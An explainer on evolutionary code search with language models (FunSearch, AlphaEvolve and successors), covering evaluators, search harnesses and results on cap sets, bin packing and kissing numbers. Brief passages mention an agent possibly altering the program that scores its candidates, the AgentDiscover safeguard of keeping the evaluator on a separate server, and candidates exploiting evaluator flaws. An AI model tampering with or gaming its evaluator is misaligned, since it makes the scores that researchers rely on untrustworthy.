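# Discovery by evolutionary code search against automated evaluators

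## What is evolutionary code search, and what does an automated evaluator do?

In evolutionary code search, a language model writes many variants of a computer program, a second program runs and scores each variant, and the best ones go back to the model as material for the next round. People use the method to look for new mathematical objects, faster algorithms and more efficient ways to run large computer systems. The two best-known systems are FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind.

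A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that text is computer code, so a model given a function and asked to improve it will write a new version. The new version often runs, but it may not be any better, because language models also produce fluent nonsense. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, who introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, thought their model made little use of the context of each problem. They treated it as a source of varied, grammatical programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

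The evaluator picks out the interesting candidates. It is a program that runs a candidate and returns its score without human judgement. A candidate is one program, or the object that the program produces. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) defines the evaluator as a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers, which the search tries to maximize. Its simplest example comes from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the required property, and returns its size. Other evaluators do far more computation, such as training a machine-learning model and measuring its performance.

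The user has to supply the evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, ask customers for a working "seed" program and a script that scores its descendants. It is unclear how much effort this takes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed at most a few hours to set up a typical one. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they rewarded before the search headed toward valid solutions. Perhaps a good evaluator can take much longer to write than a first version.

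### A small example

An example problem is to choose as many whole numbers from 1 to 20 as possible so that no three are evenly spaced. For example, the set can't include 3, 7 and 11 together, because both gaps are 4.

The obvious approach is to count up from 1 greedily, taking every number that does not complete an evenly spaced triple with two numbers already in the set. This takes 1 and 2, skips 3, takes 4 and 5, and skips 6 to 9. The first eight numbers taken are 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14, and the next is 28.

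Eight is not the best possible. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or OEIS, a reference catalogue for mathematicians, lists a set of nine: 1, 2, 6, 7, 9, 14, 15, 18, 20. Nobody needs to take this on trust. Nine numbers contain 84 triples, and a few lines of the programming language Python can test them all:

```python
from itertools import combinations

def evaluate(candidate, n=20):
    s = sorted(set(candidate))          # drop repeats, sort
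    if any(x not in range(1, n + 1) for x in s):
        return None                     # a number outside 1..n
    for a, b, c in combinations(s, 3):  # every triple
        if b - a == c - b:
            return None                 # evenly spaced: invalid
    return len(s)                       # score = size of the set
```

This is a complete evaluator. It returns 8 for the greedy set, 9 for the better one, and no score for a set that breaks the rule. Without the range check, a candidate could get any score by returning enough powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, and so on), since no three of them are evenly spaced.

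The nine-number set is a construction, meaning an explicit object whose existence proves something. Here it proves that the answer is at least nine, which is a lower bound. An upper bound would put a ceiling on the answer, and no single example can do that: somebody has to rule out every set of ten. From 1 to 20 there are 184,756 of those, few enough for a computer to try each one, and all of them fail. The two bounds meet, so the answer is exactly nine. (Where the aim is to make something small, such as the number of multiplications in an algorithm, a construction gives an upper bound instead.)

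The bounds are still far apart for long ranges. In 1946 Felix Behrend constructed sets from the numbers 1 to N whose size is about N divided by e^(C√log N), where C is a constant. For almost eighty years, mathematicians improved only a vanishing term in that expression, according to *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds for three-term progression-free sets* (2026). They have now improved the constant as well, and the 2026 paper improves it again. The best upper bound has roughly the sixth root of log N where Behrend's formula has the square root.

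### Why checking is easier than solving

There are 167,960 ways to choose nine numbers from 20. McNew (2015), in *Number of subsets of [1..n] of maximal size...*, counted the sets of the largest possible size that obey the rule, and for 20 there are two. One is the set above, and the other must be its mirror image, made by subtracting each number from 21. So a random choice of nine succeeds about once in 84,000 tries, while checking a choice takes at most 84 comparisons.

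The gap between the work of testing one set and the work of searching all of them widens quickly, because each number added to the range doubles the number of possible sets. The last term listed in OEIS's *Smallest k such that n numbers may be picked in {1,...,k}* is 209, the smallest k that allows 43 numbers. A computer can test a set of 43 numbers almost instantly by checking its 12,341 triples, but the numbers from 1 to 209 have about 8 × 10^62 subsets. Programs that discard hopeless branches early have found exact answers up to this point and very little further.

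Many other problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers posed it in 1971, and most expect the answer to be no. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that it was still open in late November 2026.

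Evolutionary code search does not need an answer to that question. A problem is "hard" in this sense if no known method is fast on every case of it, but a method that falls well short of that standard can still find a very good solution to the case at hand. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of practical problems that today's methods cannot handle. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system for problems in this hard-to-solve class.

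### Why search for a program and not for the object

One could search for the set of numbers directly using local search, or hill-climbing, which starts with a valid set, swaps a number or two, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. On the small example, this gets stuck at the greedy set of eight. No number can be added to that set, and the nearer of the two nine-number sets shares only 1, 2 and 14 with it, so the search would have to remove the other five numbers at once.

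Now write the greedy rule as a program that accepts a choice of starting numbers:

```python
def build(n, start):
    s = list(start)
    for k in range(s[-1] + 1, n + 1):
        if all(2*b - a != k for a, b in combinations(s, 2)):
            s.append(k)                 # k completes no triple
    return s
```

Calling `build(20, [1])` returns the greedy eight, while `build(20, [1, 2, 6])` returns the best possible nine. Changing a few characters in the program replaces most of the object, so a single edit can make a jump that small swaps could not. Somebody still has to guess that 1, 2, 6 is worth trying. In evolutionary code search, the language model makes such guesses, and one run of the evaluator shows whether a guess was good.

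Programs can also be much shorter than the objects they generate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use a few lines of code to generate one of the constructions in the FunSearch paper, a list of more than 200,000 vectors. They suspect that their search could reach such large objects because most problems people care about have some structure, which code can describe concisely. Georgiev and colleagues similarly argue that a search that edits objects directly can get trapped among countless messy near-misses. Simple programs would produce few of these, whereas the best object often has a neat description and can be reached through several different programs. Program search needs some such advantage because a call to a language model takes vastly more compute than swapping one element of a set, so the search can test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

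People can also read a short program, and sometimes prove things about it. The greedy set has a one-line description, which OEIS's *Szekeres's sequence* gives in a slightly different form. A number belongs if subtracting 1 and writing the result in base 3 produces no digit 2. Up to a million, 8,192 numbers meet this rule. A short proof shows that no three of them are evenly spaced. Suppose three were, and call them x, y and z after subtracting 1 from each, so that x + z = 2y. Their base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, so the digits of 2y are all 0 or 2. Adding x to z involves no carrying, and two digits that are each 0 or 1 can only make 0 as 0 + 0 and 2 as 1 + 1. Hence x and z agree in every digit and are the same number. A reader could have learned very little from a bare list of the 8,192 numbers. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who collaborated on FunSearch, made the same point about its programs: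 "When I study them, I learn something" (quoted in Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), *FunSearch*).

A program can also run at sizes other than the one it was written for, though it may not do well there. The table compares the two versions of `build` with the best possible sizes from OEIS.

| Range | Starting from 1 | Starting from 1, 2, 6 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
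| 1 to 20 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 41 | 16 | 13 | 16 |

An evaluator that scored candidates only at size 20 would have given the better score to the edit that wins there, even though that edit loses at sizes 14 and 41. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a rule for every size, they scored each program across a range of sizes, hoping AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in the small cases. They found this harder than working at one fixed size, but it produced some of their most exciting results.

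For objects with no known short description, the same team evolved programs that search for the object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast trials. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that construct the object directly suit highly symmetric objects, and search programs suit the rest. The evolved search programs are hard to interpret, but anyone can still check and study the objects they find.

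### A short history

The idea of evolving programs is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza described in a 1994 article, a computer keeps a population of programs and builds new ones from the highest scorers by making random changes and splicing pieces of one program into another. The changes were the method's weak point, because people had to design and tune the mutation rules by hand, and a random edit to working code usually breaks it. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model to make the mutations. In 2023, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues combined programs by showing a model several at once and asking for another. A model trained on a lot of human code tends to make changes that a programmer might make, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that genetic programming lacked this bias toward human-like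 code.

FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, applied this approach to open problems in mathematics. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from a fairly small model. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Its evaluators can run for hours on many machines, and with stronger models it needs only thousands of samples. Other developers soon released similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and made the system generally available on July 9, 2026.

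## How does the search work, step by step?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run the same basic loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs. They differ in the harness, which is simpler in FunSearch. The harness is the human-designed code around the language model that determines what goes into the model's prompt and which programs are kept.

### FunSearch

A person starts by writing the evaluator and a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left open. For the evenly-spaced-numbers problem, a skeleton in FunSearch's style would look like this:

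```python
def solve(n):                       # fixed, written by a person
    order = sorted(range(1, n + 1), key=lambda k: -priority(k, n))
    s = []
    for k in order:                 # highest priority first
        if fits(k, s):              # k completes no evenly spaced triple
            s.append(k)
    return s

def priority(k, n):                 # open: the model rewrites this
    return 0
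```

The skeleton goes through the numbers in order of priority and takes each one that fits. If every priority is zero, Python leaves the numbers in ascending order and the program returns the familiar greedy set. FunSearch's skeleton for cap sets, its best-known problem, has the same shape but sorts vectors. (A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three lie on a line, where counting wraps round from 2 to 0.)

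Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a skeleton usually improved the results, because the model used all its samples on the hard decision and had fewer chances to break the rest of the program. A skeleton can also rule out good programs, but this one rules out no valid set, since a function that gave the best set's members the highest priorities would produce that set.

To build a prompt, FunSearch takes two earlier versions of the open function and sorts them by score. It names the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of `priority_v2` with nothing under it. A language model trained to continue code will fill in the missing function, and the numbering implies that the new version should improve on the other two. Two examples worked better than one, and adding more helped little.

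The model writes four continuations of each prompt. An evaluator then runs each one on several inputs, such as different sizes of the problem, and combines the results into one score, for example by taking the mean. It discards any program that crashes, returns an invalid object or exceeds the time or memory limit, which for cap sets were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes. The rest go into the database.

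If every prompt contained close relatives of one early success, the model would keep producing similar programs, and the search could get stuck. FunSearch therefore divides its database of programs into ten separate populations, or islands, which all start from the same initial program. It takes both examples in a prompt from one island and adds the resulting programs to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and empties the bottom five. It restarts each of these with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

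Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input. It picks group i with probability

p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T),

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that sets how much chance weaker groups get. T starts at 0.1, falls toward zero over 30,000 programs, and then jumps back. Even at 0.1, a group whose score is higher by 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked (e^10). So the choice within an island is often close to "take the best", and much of the variety probably comes from having ten islands. Once it has a group, FunSearch favours the shorter programs in it.

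The main results took on the order of a million samples. One search generated about two million programs while looking for a particular admissible set, an object used to build large cap sets from small ones. In the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating this search on Google Cloud would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400, with 15 graphics processors running the model and five servers running 32 evaluators each. On average, each program would cost less than a tenth of a cent and take about 14 seconds of evaluator time.

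This estimate is the price of one attempt with StarCoder, an open model. The main results came from Codey, a Google model, which found the complete set in two of five runs. StarCoder did not find it in any run.

### An illustration: two invented generations

The run below is invented, but the scores are what an evaluator would return for these functions. The range is now 1 to 26. The greedy set still has eight members, and the largest possible set has eleven, according to OEIS. To keep the example short, the model writes three functions per prompt and there is one island.

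| Generation | Body of `priority` | Order of trying the numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `return 0` | Smallest first | 8 |
| 1 | `return k` | Largest first | 8 |
| 1 | `return k % 2` | Odd numbers first | 9 |
| 1 | `return 1 / (k - 13)` | None: divides by zero at 13 | Discarded |
| 2 | `return (k + 1) % 2` | Even numbers first | 9 |
| 2 | `return abs(k - (n + 1) / 2)` | From both ends inward | 10 |
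| 2 | `return -abs(k - (n + 1) / 2)` | From the middle outward | 8 |

The first prompt can only contain the starting function. For the second, the harness draws the starting function and the new best one, so the model receives this text to continue:

```python
def priority_v0(k, n):
    return 0

def priority_v1(k, n):
    return k % 2

def priority_v2(k, n):
```

The best program of the second generation works inward from the ends, which neither of its parents does, and takes 1, 26, 2, 25, 4, 23, 5, 22, 10 and 17, in that order. The model generated both this approach and starting from the middle as guesses, and the evaluator scored working inward higher. The odd-first and even-first functions both score 9, so they would share a group, and the odd-first one is slightly more likely to appear in the next prompt because it is slightly shorter.

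### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve removes most of FunSearch's restrictions. The user adds comments to an existing code file to mark the start and end of each block the system may change. The code outside the blocks stays fixed and connects them to the evaluator. The starting version has to be complete, but Novikov and colleagues say it can be as crude as functions that return constants.

AlphaEvolve's prompts are much longer than FunSearch's. They contain instructions, the program to improve, several earlier programs, and their scores. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers. AlphaEvolve can also vary the wording at random and have the model write suggestions for the prompt, which it evolves in a separate database.

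The model answers with patches. Each patch quotes some lines exactly as they stand in the current program and gives the lines that should replace them. In simplified form, the winning edit from the illustration would be:

```text
SEARCH
    return k % 2
REPLACE
    return abs(k - (n + 1) / 2)
```

Patches let the model change distant parts of a long file in one answer without copying out everything in between. In one example from the AlphaEvolve paper, the model edits a program that trains an image classifier. It first explains in a few sentences that the network is too small and needs protection against overfitting. One patch then increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six, and another changes the training method. For short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead.

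The search in the 2025 paper used two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces most of the suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and occasionally produces a better one. Georgiev and colleagues tested how much a stronger model adds by comparing it with a cheap model that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published bound at the lowest cost, a few dollars per success. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheap ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

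Testing a candidate can take far more computation than it did in FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each one, spread over many machines so that the search does not stall. To save computation by dropping weak candidates early, AlphaEvolve can test in increasingly difficult stages, and a candidate advances only if it has done well enough so far. Suppose a first test takes one compute-hour and rejects 90% of candidates. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 11,000 compute-hours instead of 100,000.

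Staged tests can also reject a program that would win at a later stage. In the example from the previous section, starting from 1, 2, 6 loses at size 14 but wins at size 20, so a first stage at size 14 might have rejected it.

An evaluator can return several scores at once, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues report that this often helps even when the user cares about only one of them. They suggest that programs which excel in different ways tend to have different structures, so the prompts built from them are more varied. For qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, a separate call to a language model can grade the program. The user has less reason to trust this grade than a count or a measurement, because it is an opinion.

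Novikov and colleagues describe the database only briefly. It combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. If the feature is length, for instance, a short program with a mediocre score is kept as long as no other program of similar length scores higher. It can then appear in a later prompt, when its idea may be useful.

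The whole loop fits in a few lines:

```text
until the budget runs out:
    parent, others = pick from the database
    prompt = instructions + others with scores + parent with scores
    patch  = the language model's answer to the prompt
    child  = parent with the patch applied
    scores = run the evaluator on child, stage by stage
    store child and its scores in the database
return the best program in the database
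```

In practice, many copies of these steps run at once, and each waits for others only when it needs their results. The comparison in the table comes from Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | One function of 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time per test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
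| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small; larger ones gave no benefit | The strongest available; better ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Programs, scores, feedback and background |
| Scores | One | One or several |

### Choosing what to evolve

The user also has to decide whether to evolve the object itself, a program that builds it (as in FunSearch), or a program that searches for it within a time limit.

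AlphaEvolve's mathematical work mostly used a version of the last option in which each search program starts from the best object found so far. Novikov and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve that object, and scored the program on the result. The programs that score well early in a run therefore make large improvements to a random or simple object, while those that score well later make fine adjustments to an already good one.

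Passing an object through a chain of programs makes a good one easier to reach, but it also makes the result harder to trace, because running the last program from scratch may not reproduce it. The search also needs a lot of ordinary computing, since running 3,000 candidates for 1,000 seconds each takes over 800 processor-hours. Georgiev and colleagues could shorten the wait by running up to 20 threads at once instead of two, but the faster runs needed more model calls in total.

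Partway through a run, the evolved programs can change from constructing a solution directly to searching for one. *OpenEvolve* (2025), the launch article for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, describes a run whose task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The first program put the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal arrangement had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid had reached 2.32. The final program replaced fixed patterns with a standard numerical optimizer and scored 2.634, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. The developer contributed to this switch by enlarging the population and rewriting the instructions to suggest optimization techniques when progress stalled.

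### Newer designs

Anyone can now run this kind of search with OpenEvolve. An example configuration in its documentation keeps 500 programs on five islands and puts the three best programs and two deliberately different ones into each prompt. It also passes error messages back to the model, so the model can use them in its next attempt. According to the documentation, one iteration costs between 1 and 60 cents, depending on the model and the length of the code, so a run of 1,000 iterations would cost $10 to $600.

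Other designs try to get more out of each sample. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that can choose parents using a weight that is the product of two factors. The first rises from 0 to 1 as a program's score climbs past the median. The second is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program has. A median program with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while an excellent one with nine offspring gets at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The system therefore becomes less likely to choose a good program as it tries more variations of it.

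ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with those already on its island before running it. If the code is too similar to an existing program, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system rejects trivial variants. When several language models are available, it sends more requests to those whose edits have recently improved most on the parent programs. Every few generations, a model summarizes what has worked and adds advice to the prompts. On the circle problem, ShinkaEvolve used 150 samples to find a better packing than AlphaEvolve's.

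A prompt has room for only a few long programs. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) replaces most of the old programs with short notes on what each edit changed and how it affected the score. Only the program to be edited appears in full. Across five kinds of task, this cut the amount of text processed by about 37% on average, with results as good or better.

All these harnesses consist of rules that seemed sensible and worked in tests, and none of the rules tells the user when to stop. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, derive their rules from statistics. They treat the search as an attempt to draw programs x from the distribution

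p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(βR(x)),

where p₀(x) is the probability that the language model would write x given only the problem, R(x) is the program's score, and β sets how much the score counts. With β at zero, this is just the model's own output. As β grows, high-scoring programs take over.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so SMCEvolve approaches it by raising β from zero in steps, using standard sequential Monte Carlo. At each step it redraws its population, giving higher-scoring programs more copies. The model then proposes edits to each program, either patches or full rewrites, with or without other programs as inspiration. SMCEvolve accepts every edit that raises the score. If an edit lowers the score by d, it accepts the edit with probability e^(−βd), using the current value of β. With β at 10, it would accept a drop of 0.1 about 37% of the time and a drop of 0.5 less than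 1% of the time. The size of each increase in β depends on how evenly the population's weights are spread, and the search stops when β reaches its target.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu prove a bound on the number of model calls needed to get within a chosen distance of p*. The proof assumes an acceptance rule that uses the probabilities that the model would propose each edit and its reverse. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so the working system leaves them out and uses the scores alone. The bound therefore applies to an idealized version of SMCEvolve. It guarantees a good sample from p*, but that sample need not include the best possible program.

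Another approach is to let the model decide how to search, rather than fixing the procedure in advance. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDiscover* that a fixed harness makes poor use of what a strong model knows about search methods, because the model only proposes the next candidate. They give the search to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps. The agent chooses which past attempts to read, runs its own experiments, writes tools, and decides when to submit a candidate.

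A database stores every idea, candidate and lesson, and records which came from which. With a single query, for example, the agent can find the best candidate for each idea, which is the MAP-Elites rule. In a test with eight sessions, agents that read the same history from ordinary files made 1.4 times as many model calls before their first submission as agents that used the database.

When the agent stalls, or its accumulated text becomes too long to reread efficiently, it records what it has learned and ends the session. A new agent starts with an empty context and the same database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that restarting after more than five candidates without progress raised both the chance of an improvement and its size. They suggest that a new agent is less influenced by earlier reasoning. Between sessions, an optional second agent can read the transcripts and write advice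 for the next session.

An agent that can run any code for hours might change the program that scores its candidates. AgentDiscover therefore keeps this evaluator on a separate server, outside the agent's workspace. The agent submits a candidate and gets back its score and the number of submissions remaining.

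## What did it discover in combinatorics and other mathematics?

### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. These are sets of points in an n-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3^n points in total. Three different points lie on a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. This includes lines that wrap around the edges of the grid, such as (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1). A cap set contains no three points on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension. The card game SET is the four-dimensional case. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and at most 20 cards can be on the table without three of them forming a valid triple.

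In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points:

```text
2   .   .   .
1   X   X   .
0   X   X   .
    0   1   2
```

Each of the five empty positions completes a line with two of the X's. The top right corner, for example, lies on a diagonal with (0,0) and (1,1). No other arrangement can hold five points either. A row can hold at most two, so five points would have to split into rows of two, two and one. Let P be the point that is alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, including its row, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three. One of those lines then holds two of them, which makes three with P.

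Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. FunSearch matched the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, people had set the record of 496 by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch found a set of 512 without being told how to combine smaller sets. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can check the set quickly by confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

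Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, someone who stopped after ten runs would have missed it about three times in four.

The winning function is untidy but has a visible pattern, in which a vector's priority depends on whether entries counted from the front match entries counted from the back. The researchers called these matches reflections and used them to write the set out explicitly as four groups of 128 vectors. One group consists of the vectors with no zeros in which at least two of three particular pairs of entries match. Parts of the construction closely resemble the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is optimal in dimension 6.

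### The growth rate, and a symmetry in the code

How fast the largest cap set grows with dimension is a bigger question than the record in any one dimension. Attaching every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set whose size is the product of the two sizes and whose dimension is the sum of the two dimensions. So a cap set of size c in dimension n guarantees growth by a factor of at least c^(1/n) per dimension, and the best such factor is called the capacity. The 512-point set in dimension 8 doesn't improve the lower bound on the capacity, since 512^(1/8) is about 2.181, while the older 112-point set in dimension 6 gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.196.

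FunSearch improved the capacity bound through admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same places. Among any three vectors, there must be a position where the entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order. The set can have at most one vector for each way to place the non-zero entries, and a set that reaches this limit is called full-size.

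The first success was a full-size set of 792 vectors with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and saw that it grouped the positions into four triples, (1, 5, 9), (2, 6, 10), (3, 7, 11) and (4, 8, 12). They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any triple leaves it unchanged. There are 3^4 = 81 combinations of these rotations, so a search limited to symmetric sets can decide whether to include up to 81 vectors at once.

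With this restriction, FunSearch could handle much larger cases. It found a full-size set of 3,003 vectors with n = 15 and a partial set with n = 24 that has 237,984 of the 346,104 possible vectors. The partial set raised the lower bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years, but this closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756. The improvement was much more repeatable than the 512-point set, since every run on admissible sets beat the old bound.

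The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, considers this exchange between program and mathematician the most interesting part of the project. He credits Jordan Ellenberg with noticing the symmetry and thinks Ellenberg deserves nearly all the credit for the exchange. He adds that the exchange depended on FunSearch's output being readable code.

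### Bin packing

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to evolve a rule of thumb for online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

The evolved rules usually follow best fit only when the item almost fills the bin. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 45 and 80 units left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which may be too small for any later item. The short rule printed in the paper puts it in the second, leaving the bins with 45 and 50 units. If the first bin had only 31 units left, both rules would put the item there.

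The researchers evolved one rule on small generated problems, then tested it on four standard collections of problems that played no part in the search. On the collection with the smallest problems, the rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit. On the collection with the largest problems, it used 2.47% more, against 4.94%. On simulated data with 100,000 items, whose sizes followed a distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems, an evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than the minimum, against 3.79% for best fit.

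The 512-point cap set proves that a cap set of that size exists, but the packing rules have only been shown to do well on the kinds of data people have tried.

### AlphaEvolve's first fifty problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counts 13 improvements: seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics.

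The most publicized improvement was to the kissing number in 11 dimensions. A kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Six coins fit around a seventh on a table, so the kissing number in two dimensions is 6. In three dimensions, a case Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694, it is 12. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians knew only that it was between 592 and 868. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound to 593 by finding an arrangement with that many balls.

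In the evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues describe for this problem, a candidate is a list of directions, each of which places a ball of radius 1 against the central one. If the centres of two balls are a distance d < 2 apart, the balls overlap and the evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d. A total penalty of zero means the arrangement is valid. Because computers round numbers, the search often gets only very close to zero. Once the penalty falls below about 10^−20, simple mathematical results can show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

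AlphaEvolve also improved a bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as rarely as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, putting 1 and 2 in A makes the difference −2 occur twice, while putting 1 and 4 in A makes all four differences distinct. For large n, the smallest achievable count for the most common difference is about c × n, where c is a constant. Earlier work had shown that c lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924.

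### The 67-problem study

The first paper described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had made improvements. Davis complained about this because a success rate means more when readers can also see the failures. He asked, for example, whether the team had tried kissing numbers in any dimension other than 11. Later in 2025, Georgiev and colleagues largely addressed this complaint by reporting on all 67 problems they had tried, including some they had attempted only briefly. Their table of kissing numbers covers dimensions 1 to 11, and they report an improvement only in dimension 11.

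The team tested AlphaEvolve on both solved and unsolved problems from the literature, so that they could compare some of its results with known answers. Most of the problems involve finding upper and lower bounds on a quantity. AlphaEvolve could usually help with only one of the two, because it produces constructions. When a problem allowed any function, the team restricted the search to a manageable family, such as step functions with a fixed number of steps.

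AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most problems and improved it for several. One of the clearer gains was on a 64 by 64 grid of points, where the task is to choose as many points as possible with no three forming an isosceles triangle. An earlier group had found a set of 110 points and guessed that 112 were possible, but failed to find such a set in many months. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 in a few days, with help from the researchers, who told it that good sets probably have a nearly central fourfold symmetry and keep most of their points near the edge.

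AlphaEvolve also found a tighter packing of 11 unit cubes into a larger cube, reducing the larger cube's side length from the previous best of about 2.912 to 2.895. It found a three-dimensional "sofa" that can get round two corners in a corridor and has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

Expert advice often improved AlphaEvolve's results greatly. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of every d-th term, stopped at any point, stays between −2 and 2, whatever d is. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 by itself, and 380 after the researchers suggested a multiplicative pattern (where term 6, for example, is the product of terms 2 and 3). Another problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat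 the record on it until the researchers showed it code for a known construction called a Singer difference set. Sometimes telling it that a better answer existed was enough. For one family of grids, it found much better constructions as soon as the prompt gave the achievable size.

AlphaEvolve also failed on some problems. On a problem comparing the numbers of sums and differences in a set, it reached a bound of about 1.21 in a few hours, although a classical construction gives 1.2715. It did not beat any records for placing points in a square so that every three form a large triangle. It also found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including those of Sidorenko and Crouzeix, but that result is hard to interpret because a true conjecture has no counterexamples.

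One apparent success turned out to be misleading. The sum-product problem asks for sets of numbers that produce few different sums and also few different products. On grids of about a billion numbers, AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better than a known growth rate of N^(3/2). On closer inspection, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sizes being relatively small and would become negligible as N grew. They advise caution with such evidence wherever the long-run behaviour sets in slowly. (The researchers also met candidates that exploited flaws in the evaluator, which a later section covers.)

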